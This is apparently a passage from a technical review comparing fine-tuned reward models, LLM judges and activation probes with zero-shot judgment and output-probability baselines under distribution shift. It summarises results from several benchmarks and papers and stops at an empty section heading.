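On the Reasoning subset of RewardBench, the prompted judge scored 76.6%. GenRM scored 70.8% and the Bradley–Terry model did worse than guessing, although both had been trained on reasoning problems. One trained method, STaR-DPO, did generalize to new problems, scoring 87.2%.

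On the other three subsets, the prompted judge scored 78.0%, the best of any method. STaR-DPO came closest, at 75.0%. This is a clear case of no trained method beating zero-shot judgment, with an instruction-tuned model and a baseline that involves actual judgment. It also suggests that the narrow training made the model worse at judging chat and safety, since STaR-DPO started as the same model and scored three points lower.

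### Reasoning and the majority vote

Much of the prompted judge's performance comes from the reasoning it writes before its verdict. When it had to answer immediately with a letter, it scored 52.3% on UltraFeedback and 60.6% on RewardBench. Reasoning added about 15 points on each.

Training looks more useful when the untrained model answers immediately than when it reasons first. GenRM, which also answers immediately, scores 78.9% on RewardBench, 18 points above the untrained model without reasoning and one to four points above it with reasoning. Both comparisons are fair, but only the first isolates what training adds to a quick verdict. Developers who have time for slower verdicts need the second to decide whether to train at all.

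The scores for judges that reason are also based on majority votes over 32 samples. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often. If the samples are independent and a judge picks the right response 60% of the time on some pair, the majority is right about 87% of the time, but if the judge is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 13%. Voting therefore helps overall only if the judge is right more often than not on most of the pairs where its answer varies between samples.

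Voting did help STaR-DPO. After UltraFeedback training, it helped more on unfamiliar data, adding 1.5 points on UltraFeedback and 3.4 on RewardBench. After UltraInteract training, it added just under five points on both. With a single sample, the UltraFeedback-trained version scored 79.2% on RewardBench, almost the same as GenRM. So most of STaR-DPO's overall lead over GenRM came from writing 32 comparisons for each pair, which takes far more compute than reading off one letter.

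### Explanations written with the answer in view

The three judges trained to reason started from the same weights and preference data but transferred very differently. The scores below are from the third round, with the 32-sample vote.

| Judge | UltraFeedback source: own test | UltraFeedback source: RewardBench | UltraInteract source: own test | UltraInteract source: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
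| Prompted, no training | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| STaR-DPO | 73.6% | 82.6% | 90.2% | 79.2% |
| Rationalizer | 73.2% | 69.5% | 90.8% | 58.2% |

The Rationalizer did as well as STaR-DPO on the source and much worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. With UltraInteract, its source accuracy rose from 85.1% to 88.6% to 90.8% over the three rounds, while its RewardBench accuracy fell from 68.6% to 61.4% to 58.2%. A developer with only source labels would have kept the final version, which was the worst of the three on RewardBench.

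Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations were unlike anything the judge would have written. The judge could imitate them on familiar pairs but produced a different kind of reasoning on unfamiliar ones. Another of their experiments partly supports this. When GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for the first round of STaR-SFT, RewardBench accuracy was 69.6%, and two further rounds on the judge's own reasoning raised it to 78.3%. But when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the first round's reasoning, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over the same two further rounds. If unfamiliar reasoning were the whole problem, training on the judge's own reasoning should have raised accuracy in both cases.

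A simpler possible explanation is that the Rationalizer's weights moved further from the original model, since its learning rate was 20 times that of STaR-SFT. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Response probability as a reward

DPO was originally a way to train a language model to give better responses, and a model trained like this also contains a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response $y$ is

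$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. A response scores well if training made it more likely. STaR-DPO uses the same training method differently, because it changes the probability of a written judgment and takes the verdict from that judgment.

Researchers call the usual kind, with a linear layer on top, an explicit reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets, starting from three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On the training source, each kind did better about half the time. On other datasets, the explicit model did better more than 90% of the time, and across five shifted settings the implicit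 reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. For example, when a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one on the source (75.3% to 71.7%) but less accurate elsewhere (66.3% to 68.3%).

There were exceptions. When the smallest model was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, its implicit reward averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, compared with 56.3% for the explicit one.

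Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, contrary to one proposed explanation. The implicit reward depends only on the factor by which a response's probability changes, so tripling a one-in-a-billion probability gives the same reward as raising 10% to 30%. They also trained a small model to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Using its implicit reward, the model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, but it never managed to write one.

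Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact words. To show this, they work out how a single training step on one pair changes the score of a new response $\bar{y}$:

1. Assume that the activations stay fixed and training changes only the final layer.
2. For an explicit model, the change in score is proportional to
$$\langle h_{\bar{y}},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle,$$
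where $h$ is the activation vector at the end of a response, $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The new score rises if the new response's activations are more aligned with those of the chosen response. Two responses that mean the same thing usually have similar activations, so the wording matters little.
3. For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the activations before the two tokens by a coefficient $\rho$. Terms from the chosen response count positively and those from the rejected response negatively.
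4. If the two tokens are the same, $\rho$ is positive. If they differ, it can be negative, especially when each token would have been likely in the other's place.

Suppose the chosen response ends in "yes", the new one ends in "certainly", and in both places the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.3. The formula for different tokens subtracts both probabilities and adds the overlap between the two distributions, which is about $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$, so the coefficient is about −0.46. Training on "yes" lowers the score of "certainly" because raising the probability of one word leaves less for the other.

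Razin and colleagues then trained four small models on responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, and tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models were right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far below chance, as expected from the competition between synonyms. They trained all the weights, so the effect doesn't depend on the assumption in the first step. However, the training responses used only eight wordings, which makes the test unusually harsh.

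The tests on ordinary datasets used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These are average accuracies, including those of a fine-tuned judge that reads one response and gives a probability of "Yes".

| Source | Target | Linear layer | Yes/no judge | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
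| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed, consistent with the theory. But after training on general instructions, it was ten points better than the linear layer at judging mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this result. Neither they nor Lin and colleagues tested a prompted judge for comparison.

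### Scores and written verdicts

In Mahan and colleagues' experiment, GenRM's letters transferred better than the Bradley–Terry model's scores. Wang and colleagues, who also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, found that a text judge transferred better than a scalar model. The text judge led on all four RewardBench subsets, by 4.7 to 7.9 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the text judge again trailed on the source, 65.3% to 68.3%, and led on RewardBench, 78.8% to 72.8%.

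Their larger scalar model scored 74.1% on RewardBench, which is also below the 77.8% that Mahan and colleagues got by prompting the same Llama model. The text judge scored higher than both, at 80.0%. Differences in prompts or scoring between the two papers could account for a few points. Still, the scalar model's lower score fits the estimate of about 75% for Mahan and colleagues' own Bradley–Terry model.

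Wang and colleagues think that scalar models overfit because mapping a response to a score is too easy, whereas a text judge has to handle a prompt and two responses at once. They didn't test this directly, and their own algebra shows that the loss function can't be the main difference. When a judge chooses between two letters with scores $Z_a$ and $Z_b$, training it to output the right letter is the same as minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on $Z_a - Z_b$. If A is correct and the target probability is $1-\epsilon$ instead of 1, the loss becomes

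$$-\log \sigma(Z_a - Z_b) + \epsilon\,(Z_a - Z_b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With their setting of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the judge is 90% confident, at a difference of about 2.2. Without the second term, training always rewards a larger difference.

This softer target is one of two additions in GRAM, their full method, which reached 85.1% on RewardBench. The other is a first training stage in which the model learns to write pairs of responses to an instruction without knowing which is better. Leaving out this stage lowered the score by 3.9 points. Wang and colleagues report that leaving out the preference labels instead still gave comparable accuracy at ranking responses. This suggests that the labels contributed less than one might expect, and that much of the ability to compare responses came from the original model and the unlabelled text.

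Razin and colleagues' results make it unlikely that written verdicts transfer better just because they are written. Their yes/no judge did about as well as the linear layer on both shifts from UltraFeedback. After training on mathematics, it did better than the linear layer on chat and code but worse on RewardBench mathematics. This judge is given one response at a time, while GenRM and the judge from Wang and colleagues are given both, so the advantage may come from seeing the responses together. But PairRM also compares both responses, and it scored below GenRM on RewardBench. Perhaps the advantage requires both responses and a prompt that resembles the model's earlier instruction tuning, but none of these experiments varies those two factors separately.

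Researchers still group reward models by the form of their output, but these groups are too broad to predict transfer. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, sorts its baselines into prompted judges, scalar models and generative models, and describes scalar models as efficient and often strong on familiar data. STaR-DPO and the Rationalizer are both generative, but after training on the same UltraInteract pairs, STaR-DPO scored slightly above the prompted judge on RewardBench, while the Rationalizer scored far below it and 21 points below STaR-DPO. The training data also matters, since STaR-DPO beat the prompted judge overall with either data source but lost to it on chat and safety after training only on reasoning problems. A result for one trained reward model is therefore weak evidence about training in general unless it is reported with the data source, the training objective and the way the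 model gives its verdict.

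## Fine-tuned judges in new languages and on altered transcripts

By early 2024, developers had released several small open models fine-tuned to judge responses, and reported that these models matched GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on the developers' own test sets. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four of these judges more widely in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* and concluded that a fine-tuned judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4.

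Their comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning hurt the judges, because GPT-4 was far stronger than any of the judges' base models. Four later studies also tested their judges' base models. Fine-tuning made some judges worse than their base models on unfamiliar data, but more often the fine-tuned judge lost accuracy on that data and was still more accurate than its base model.

### Four early judges and GPT-4

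The judges had 7 or 13 billion parameters and did well on data like their own training data. JudgeLM matched the label on 82.4% of its test pairs, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. Prometheus grades single responses from 1 to 5, and its grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the labels, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. (The correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.)

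Accuracy fell sharply when a judge had to give a different kind of verdict. When Prometheus had to pick the better of two responses, it was right on 24.6% of JudgeLM's test pairs. Its accuracy rose to 54.2% when it graded each response separately and the grades were compared. Changing only the data did much less harm. Auto-J, another of the four, scored 72.2% on the test set of a third judge, PandaLM, which scored 69.0% on the same set. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that the judges no longer followed new instructions, rather than that they could not compare unfamiliar responses.

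Other tests support this. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept to their usual output format. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6%. Asking Auto-J or Prometheus about factual accuracy or toxicity instead of general quality made little difference to their scores. But on a safety benchmark, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's score from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it had not entirely lost the ability to adapt to the prompt.

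The judges did worst on the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. They scored between 17% and 47%, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Scores below 50% mean that the judges tended to prefer the worse answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the judges' good scores on familiar data may depend on features, such as fluency or length, that often accompany the better response without making it better. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

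Huang and colleagues trained three new models on the same data to find out what the judges had learned. One wrote its verdict as text, another used a linear output layer like that of a scalar reward model, and the third was DeBERTa, a text classifier about one-twentieth the size. They scored about equally on three of the four test sets. On the Prometheus data, their grades correlated with one another at 0.95 or more but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. Huang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. The evidence is consistent with this, but models that have all learned the same labels well will agree with one another whether or not they learned a shortcut.

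Huang and colleagues found that the judges were still useful in combination with GPT-4. They estimated each judge's confidence from its output probabilities and sent GPT-4 the half of the cases in which the judge was least confident. JudgeLM's average accuracy over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 achieved alone.

### English, Spanish and Basque

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, compared fine-tuned judges with the same instruction-tuned models used zero-shot, prompted to write feedback and then a score. Their training data was the Feedback Collection, which was also used to train Prometheus. The Feedback Collection contains about 100,000 responses, each with a scoring rubric, written feedback and a score from 1 to 5. They translated it into Spanish and Basque and updated all the weights of several models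 from the Llama family, including Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, which they tested with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

One test set, RECON, has 500 examples generated in much the same way as the training data. The other, FLASK, has 2,000 examples that people scored on criteria such as factuality and conciseness. FLASK therefore differs from the training data in both the responses and the source of the scores.

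Training usually still helped when only the language changed. On RECON, three 8-billion-parameter models trained only in English had an average correlation of 0.66 with the Spanish scores, compared with 0.47 without training, and 0.64 with the Basque scores, compared with 0.57. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, English training lowered the correlation in Spanish from 0.67 to 0.45.

The results on FLASK depended on size. The figures below are Latxa's correlations with human scores before and after training on all three languages.

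| Language | 8B, zero-shot | 8B, fine-tuned | 70B, zero-shot | 70B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Basque | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

In every language, training helped the small model but hurt the large one, and the untrained large model was the best of the four. On RECON, training improved both models. Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that prompting a large model is preferable when the only available training data comes from a different domain. They also report a second, lower set of zero-shot results for the large model (0.52, 0.42 and 0.37) without explaining the difference. Even these are above the fine-tuned results, so the conclusion holds with either set, but it is based on one large model and one target dataset.

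Their explanation is that the small model had so little ability to judge that any supervision helped, while the large one could already judge and learned harmful patterns from training. The large model gave more responses the top score of 5 with each pass through the training data. In English, its typical error on FLASK (the root mean squared difference from the human score) grew from 1.2 to 1.7 points. In Basque, the error shrank but the correlation also fell, so whether training hurt there depends on the measure.

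Training modestly improved the large model's correlation with human scores for conciseness and readability, and slightly for insightfulness. It lowered the correlation for most other criteria, with clear drops for logical correctness, factuality and harmlessness. It also made the model worse at judging metacognition, which is whether a response makes clear what its author doesn't know.

Zubiaga and colleagues connect these losses to earlier findings that fine-tuning can make models hallucinate more and behave less safely. Those findings are about what models write, so applying them to judging is a guess. Shortcut learning is another possible explanation, since conciseness and readability are visible on the surface of a response, while factual and logical errors take some checking. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the gain on insightfulness fits it less well.

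### A cue in the transcript

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested directly for a shortcut by altering a misleading feature of the data while leaving the right answer unchanged. In failure attribution, a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step where the agent went wrong. Their main dataset has 311 runs, each 30 steps long, of ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks. In one run, the agent decides that a book is ready to be put away before it has found the book. A careful judge would notice from an earlier step that the book isn't there.

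The benchmark's makers created the errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, which made it go wrong, and then letting the run resume. The log includes the agent's reasoning up to and including the faulty step, but not for the resumed steps. The last step with reasoning is therefore the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs, so always choosing that step gives 99.7% accuracy without reading any of the text.

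Xu and Gao trained LoRA adapters for two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, twice each with different random seeds. They tested the four resulting judges on tasks left out of training, with a prompt that shows the numbered steps and asks for the faulty one. All four scored 99.7% or 100%. GPT-4.1, the best zero-shot judge, scored 58.8% with the same prompt.

Xu and Gao then moved the cue by having another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, write a sentence of reasoning for each of the 6,540 empty fields after the error. Each sentence gave a purpose for the action at that step. The original text stayed the same, but the reasoning now continued to step 30. They reviewed 72 of the new sentences and found a minor problem with one. The table gives accuracy before and after this edit, with changes calculated from the raw counts.

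| Judge | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 5.5% | 6.1% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, first run | 100.0% | 2.3% | −97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, second run | 99.7% | 0.6% | −99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.4% | 46.9% | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, first run | 99.7% | 64.0% | −35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, second run | 99.7% | 68.8% | −30.9 |
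| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 58.8% | 54.7% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 57.2% | 48.2% | −9.0 |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the zero-shot judges lost at most 9. Yet the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judges still had the highest accuracy in the table. Their two runs finished 9 and 14 points above GPT-4.1, and 17 and 22 points above untrained Qwen3-8B. The first run had started about 41 points above GPT-4.1 but lost about 32 points more than GPT-4.1 did. The zero-shot judges GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not exceed 63% on any version of the data.

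Training made the smaller model a worse judge. Both runs scored below untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, although that model was close to the 3% expected from guessing among 30 steps.

### How much the shortcut explains

The fine-tuned judges did not simply pick the last step with reasoning. If they had, their answers would have moved to step 30 after the edit, but at most 8.4% of answers in any run moved there. Most of the new mistakes were spread over other late steps.

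A second edit is better evidence that the judges used the point where the reasoning stops. Xu and Gao added the same generic sentence to each empty field after the error, which lowered the four fine-tuned judges' scores by 1 to 59 points. Adding that sentence to the steps before the error, which doesn't move the stopping point, did not lower scores in the two runs they tested. After the empty fields were filled, every wrong answer from the 8-billion-parameter judges named the step just after the error, where the original reasoning had ended.

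The larger judges may have kept some of Qwen3-8B's ability to check one step against another. They may also have learned a different shortcut. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately. It found the error in every run, and still found 91% of the errors after DeepSeek's sentences were in place. Words such as "already" and "now" counted strongly towards rating a step as faulty. The classifier can't compare steps, so a judge that scores 69% on the same runs needn't be comparing them either. The lead over GPT-4.1 could therefore shrink or disappear on naturally occurring errors.

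A second benchmark, AFTraj, gives some idea of what happens there, because it contains 108 injected errors and 55 that agents made on their own. The judge reads the log one turn at a time and has to name the faulty turn when it first raises an alarm. Xu and Gao trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B, using examples of both kinds of error. The probe found 77.8% of the injected errors, compared with about 38% for the same model with only a prompt. But it found only 30.9% of the natural errors, compared with 58.2% for the prompted model. The probe still had the best overall score of the six methods tested, 62.0%, because two-thirds of the errors in the test are injected.

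The effect of error type can't be fully separated from the effect of subject, because every coding error in AFTraj was injected. Among the 68 errors in agentic tasks, the probe scored only 8.5 points higher on injected errors than on natural ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompted model still outscored the probe on those tasks, 52.9% to 39.7%.

### Newer responses and unseen questions

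A developer who trains a judge on the output of today's models will soon want to use it on the output of better ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates this by sorting open models into two groups. Models in the older, weaker group solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and those in the newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair has a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model, so the judge can't use differences in style between models to pick the correct one.

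They trained judges on explanations written by GPT-4o, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy on unseen questions for judges trained on the older models' solutions. Each cell gives accuracy on older models' solutions first, then on newer models'.

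| Starting model | Zero-shot | Supervised | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 → 27.8% | 46.1 → 41.9% | 39.4 → 33.9% | 58.5 → 55.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 → 29.1% | 45.9 → 41.9% | 56.4 → 54.9% | 56.7 → 53.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 → 38.0% | 47.5 → 46.6% | 68.6 → 65.4% | 71.4 → 65.2% |

Singh and colleagues define FutureProof as a judge's accuracy on newer models' responses minus its accuracy on older models' responses. It was negative for every fine-tuned judge, and they conclude that the judges cope poorly with newer models. But the untrained models' accuracy also fell, by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the fine-tuned judges. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the newer solutions being harder to judge, with or without training. However, judges trained on the newer models' solutions scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those solutions than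 judges trained on the older ones.

The Mistral-24B judge trained with both methods on newer solutions scored 81.3% on new solutions to questions from its training set, but 71.1% on questions it hadn't seen. The untrained model scored about 38% on each, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. The judge may have memorized some of the right answers to the training questions.

Every fine-tuned judge beat the model it started from, even when the responses were newer and the questions were unseen. The margins ranged from 5.8 to 27.5 points across the mathematics problems and a second dataset of questions from 14 subjects. This is strong evidence against a general rule that zero-shot judgment does better under distribution shift, but the shift was fairly mild because the task in both training and testing was to identify the correct solution.

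The zero-shot scores may also understate what the untrained models could do. These models were prompted for a verdict but not for reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned judges learned from full explanations. Using a different prompt, Mahan and colleagues found that reasoning alone added about 15 points to an untrained judge's score. Singh and colleagues also required the right verdict with the solutions in both orders, so some of the improvement may come from judges learning to ignore the order rather than getting better at checking mathematics.

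### More consistent verdicts

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency without labels. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. Their first measure is the share of a question's 15 pairs on which the two verdicts disagree. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed. It catches circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

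On a hard version of the test, in which one model wrote all six answers, five of six fine-tuned judges were more consistent than their starting models. For example, fine-tuning lowered the share of inconsistent pairs from 0.82 to 0.53 for M-Prometheus-7B. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, whose share rose from 0.69 to 0.76. Feng and colleagues suspect that this small model overfitted to biased training data, but they didn't test that.

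Newer prompted models were more consistent than all six fine-tuned judges. The share of inconsistent pairs was 0.39 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a judge wrote a rubric for a question and then used it for every pair, its share of inconsistent pairs fell by 16%.

A judge can be more consistent without being more accurate. For example, one that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score of zero on both measures. Across 13 prompted models, Feng and colleagues found that less consistent judges also made more errors, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 on two labelled benchmarks. But that comparison didn't include any of the six fine-tuned judges, and training on narrow data could make a judge more consistent by teaching it a shortcut.

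## Probes on hidden states against the model's own output probability

Unlike fine-tuning, training a probe can't damage the model's existing skills, but the probe can still learn a reading of the activations that works on the source data and fails on the target data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) present their ProbeDrift benchmark in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes to measure how quickly probes fail as the training data becomes less like the test data.

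These probes use a language model's activations to predict whether the model's own answer to a question or summary of a text is correct. The untrained alternative is to use the probability that the model gave that output. For short answers, this alternative beat every probe under almost every shift.

### Five sources for each target

ProbeDrift has six test datasets. SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA are question-answering sets with answers of about two words. The other three are PubMedQA, which has biomedical questions, and two sets of news summaries, with outputs of about 38 words on average. The main models are Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both without instruction tuning.

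Every probe trains on 1,800 examples. When the target is TriviaQA, for instance, those examples come from one of five sources:

- TriviaQA itself, so there is no shift.
- Nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each.
- MedQUAD, a set of medical questions.
- Three summarization datasets, with 600 examples from each.
- SamSum, a single set of chat summaries.

For the summarization targets, the two tasks swap roles in the last three settings.

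Stacey and colleagues score each method by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). They reject a model's outputs one at a time, starting with the one the method rates as most uncertain, and track the average correctness of those that remain. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve, then

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

where the oracle rejects the worst outputs first. A PRR of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

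Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones. Random rejection keeps average correctness at 0.5. The oracle's curve is 0.5, 0.67, 1, 1, which averages 0.79. A method that rejects a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one has the curve 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 1, which averages 0.67. Its PRR is its gain over random rejection, 0.17, divided by the oracle's gain, 0.29, or about 0.57.

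### Maximum sequence probability

The untrained baseline is maximum sequence probability (MSP), the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer:

$$\text{MSP} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has an MSP of 0.72. The method rates that answer as more reliable than one with an MSP of 0.3, even if they respond to different questions.

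MSP is related to zero-shot judgment, but it measures the model's confidence in its own answer without asking the model whether that answer is right. The GENIES baseline also uses probabilities, but it compares two responses to one instruction, neither of which the tested model wrote. ProbeDrift therefore shows whether a trained probe beats a signal the model already produces when it answers, but not whether the probe would beat a prompted judge.

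### Short answers

These are PRR scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three short-answer targets.

| Method | No shift | Nine other datasets | Medical questions | Three summary datasets | One summary dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Hidden states, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
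| Distance probe combined with MSP | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The first two probes are small neural networks that take as input a layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. The attention probe uses attention patterns and token probabilities. The fourth method combines MSP with a probe that measures how far the activations lie from those of training examples.

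The hybrid's 0.59 is the only score above the baseline under any shift, and the lead is probably noise. Most of these results come from a single training run, and the middle-layer probe's scores had a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs under the same shift. The lead also depends on the measure of correctness. The main measure is AlignScore, a small model that estimates whether an output is factually consistent with a reference answer. With exact match instead, the hybrid scored 0.66 and MSP 0.69. With Gemma-2-9B, the baseline scored 0.64 and no method exceeded 0.59 under a shift.

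The best simple probe also scored lower when averaged over repeated runs. On three of the six targets, its first run scored 0.36 with the nine-dataset source and 0.30 with sources from the other task, but its averages over five runs were 0.31 and 0.22.

The result doesn't depend on choosing an unusually good baseline. Stacey and colleagues tried eight other untrained measures, most of which sample several answers and check how well they agree. On Llama, these scored between 0.45 and 0.58. Even the weakest beat every trained method under the three larger shifts.

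The middle-layer probe did better after training on three summarization datasets than after training on medical questions, although the medical data is closer to the test task. Variety or answer length may matter as much as task similarity. ProbeDrift acknowledges that it can't separate these factors.

After a shift, a new probe trained on the target can still find information about correctness in the activations, but the location of that information changes. Stacey and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional projection of the activations to predict correctness. On TriviaQA, the projection's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with actual correctness when it was fitted to TriviaQA, but only 0.26 when it was fitted to the nine other datasets. Quadrupling the training data raised the middle-layer probe's score only from 0.30 to 0.32 under the largest shift in that test.

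Some design choices matter a lot under a distribution shift but little without one. Across six models, averaging over all the answer's tokens instead of reading only the last one raised PRR from 0.57 to 0.59 without a shift, and from 0.08 to 0.20 when the probe was trained on other tasks.

### Long answers and the choice of labels

Stacey and colleagues write that no probing method beats MSP under any shift, apart from the one hybrid result. Their table supports this only for short answers. On long answers with Llama, MSP scored −0.01, while the middle-layer probe scored 0.03, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.04 under the four shifts. Several other probes were also slightly ahead. These probes beat MSP only because MSP was at chance, and they were barely above chance themselves. An untrained method that compares sampled answers scored 0.10, which the middle-layer probe exceeded under only one shift.

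MSP penalizes length, which is one reason to expect it to perform poorly. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an MSP of 0.12, and 40 such tokens give 0.015. But length can't be the whole problem, since perplexity corrects for it and still scored only 0.03. A good summary can also be worded in many ways, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence about its quality.

Poor labels seem to explain part of the probes' failure. To check AlignScore and GPT-5 as graders, one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of outputs by hand for each of three datasets. On news summaries, agreement with the researcher's preferences was 0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for GPT-5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On PubMedQA, AlignScore also gave low scores to bare yes-or-no answers.

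The labels made a large difference on PubMedQA. A probe trained and tested with AlignScore labels scored 0.39 without a shift, 0.04 with the nine-dataset source and 0.19 after training on summaries. With GPT-5's grades for both, the corresponding scores were 0.69, 0.31 and 0.46. But when Stacey and colleagues trained the probe with GPT-5's grades and tested it with AlignScore, it scored −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13. The two graders evidently disagree about which long answers are correct, and a probe trained on one grader's labels scores badly on the other's. MSP has no matching GPT-5-graded score, so it is unclear whether the better-labelled probe would beat that baseline.

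GPT-5's grades helped much less for short answers. On SciQ and TriviaQA, they raised the probe's AlignScore-based PRR from 0.52 to 0.56 with the nine-dataset source and from 0.35 to 0.36 with summaries. MSP averaged about 0.64 on these datasets.

### Backing off to the baseline

If a probe is useful near its training data and misleading far from it, one remedy is to rely on it only nearby. Stacey and colleagues built a method that does this, called Hybrid Back-Off:

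1. Measure how far the new example's activations are from the training data, using Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely the data spreads in each direction.
2. Rank that distance among those of the training examples, and scale the rank to a number $R$ between 0 and 1.
3. Give MSP a weight of $R + 0.5$ if $R$ is at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The middle-layer probe gets the rest.

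An example with $R = 0.2$ gets 70% of its score from MSP and 30% from the probe. Any example further out than the typical training example gets its entire score from MSP.

On short answers with Llama, the method scored 0.66 without a shift, 0.61 with the nine-dataset source and 0.57 under each of the larger shifts. The 0.57 is the MSP score, so the method succeeds under the larger shifts by ignoring the probe. With the nine-dataset source, the mild shift, it gained 0.04 over MSP with Llama and lost 0.03 with Gemma, so training has no clear benefit even when the data changes only mildly. On long answers without a shift, the method scored 0.20 while the probe alone scored 0.32, so it also discarded useful information. A developer can use distance from the training data as a sign that the probe is unreliable, but not to tell whether the fallback is any better.

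### Probes that choose between responses

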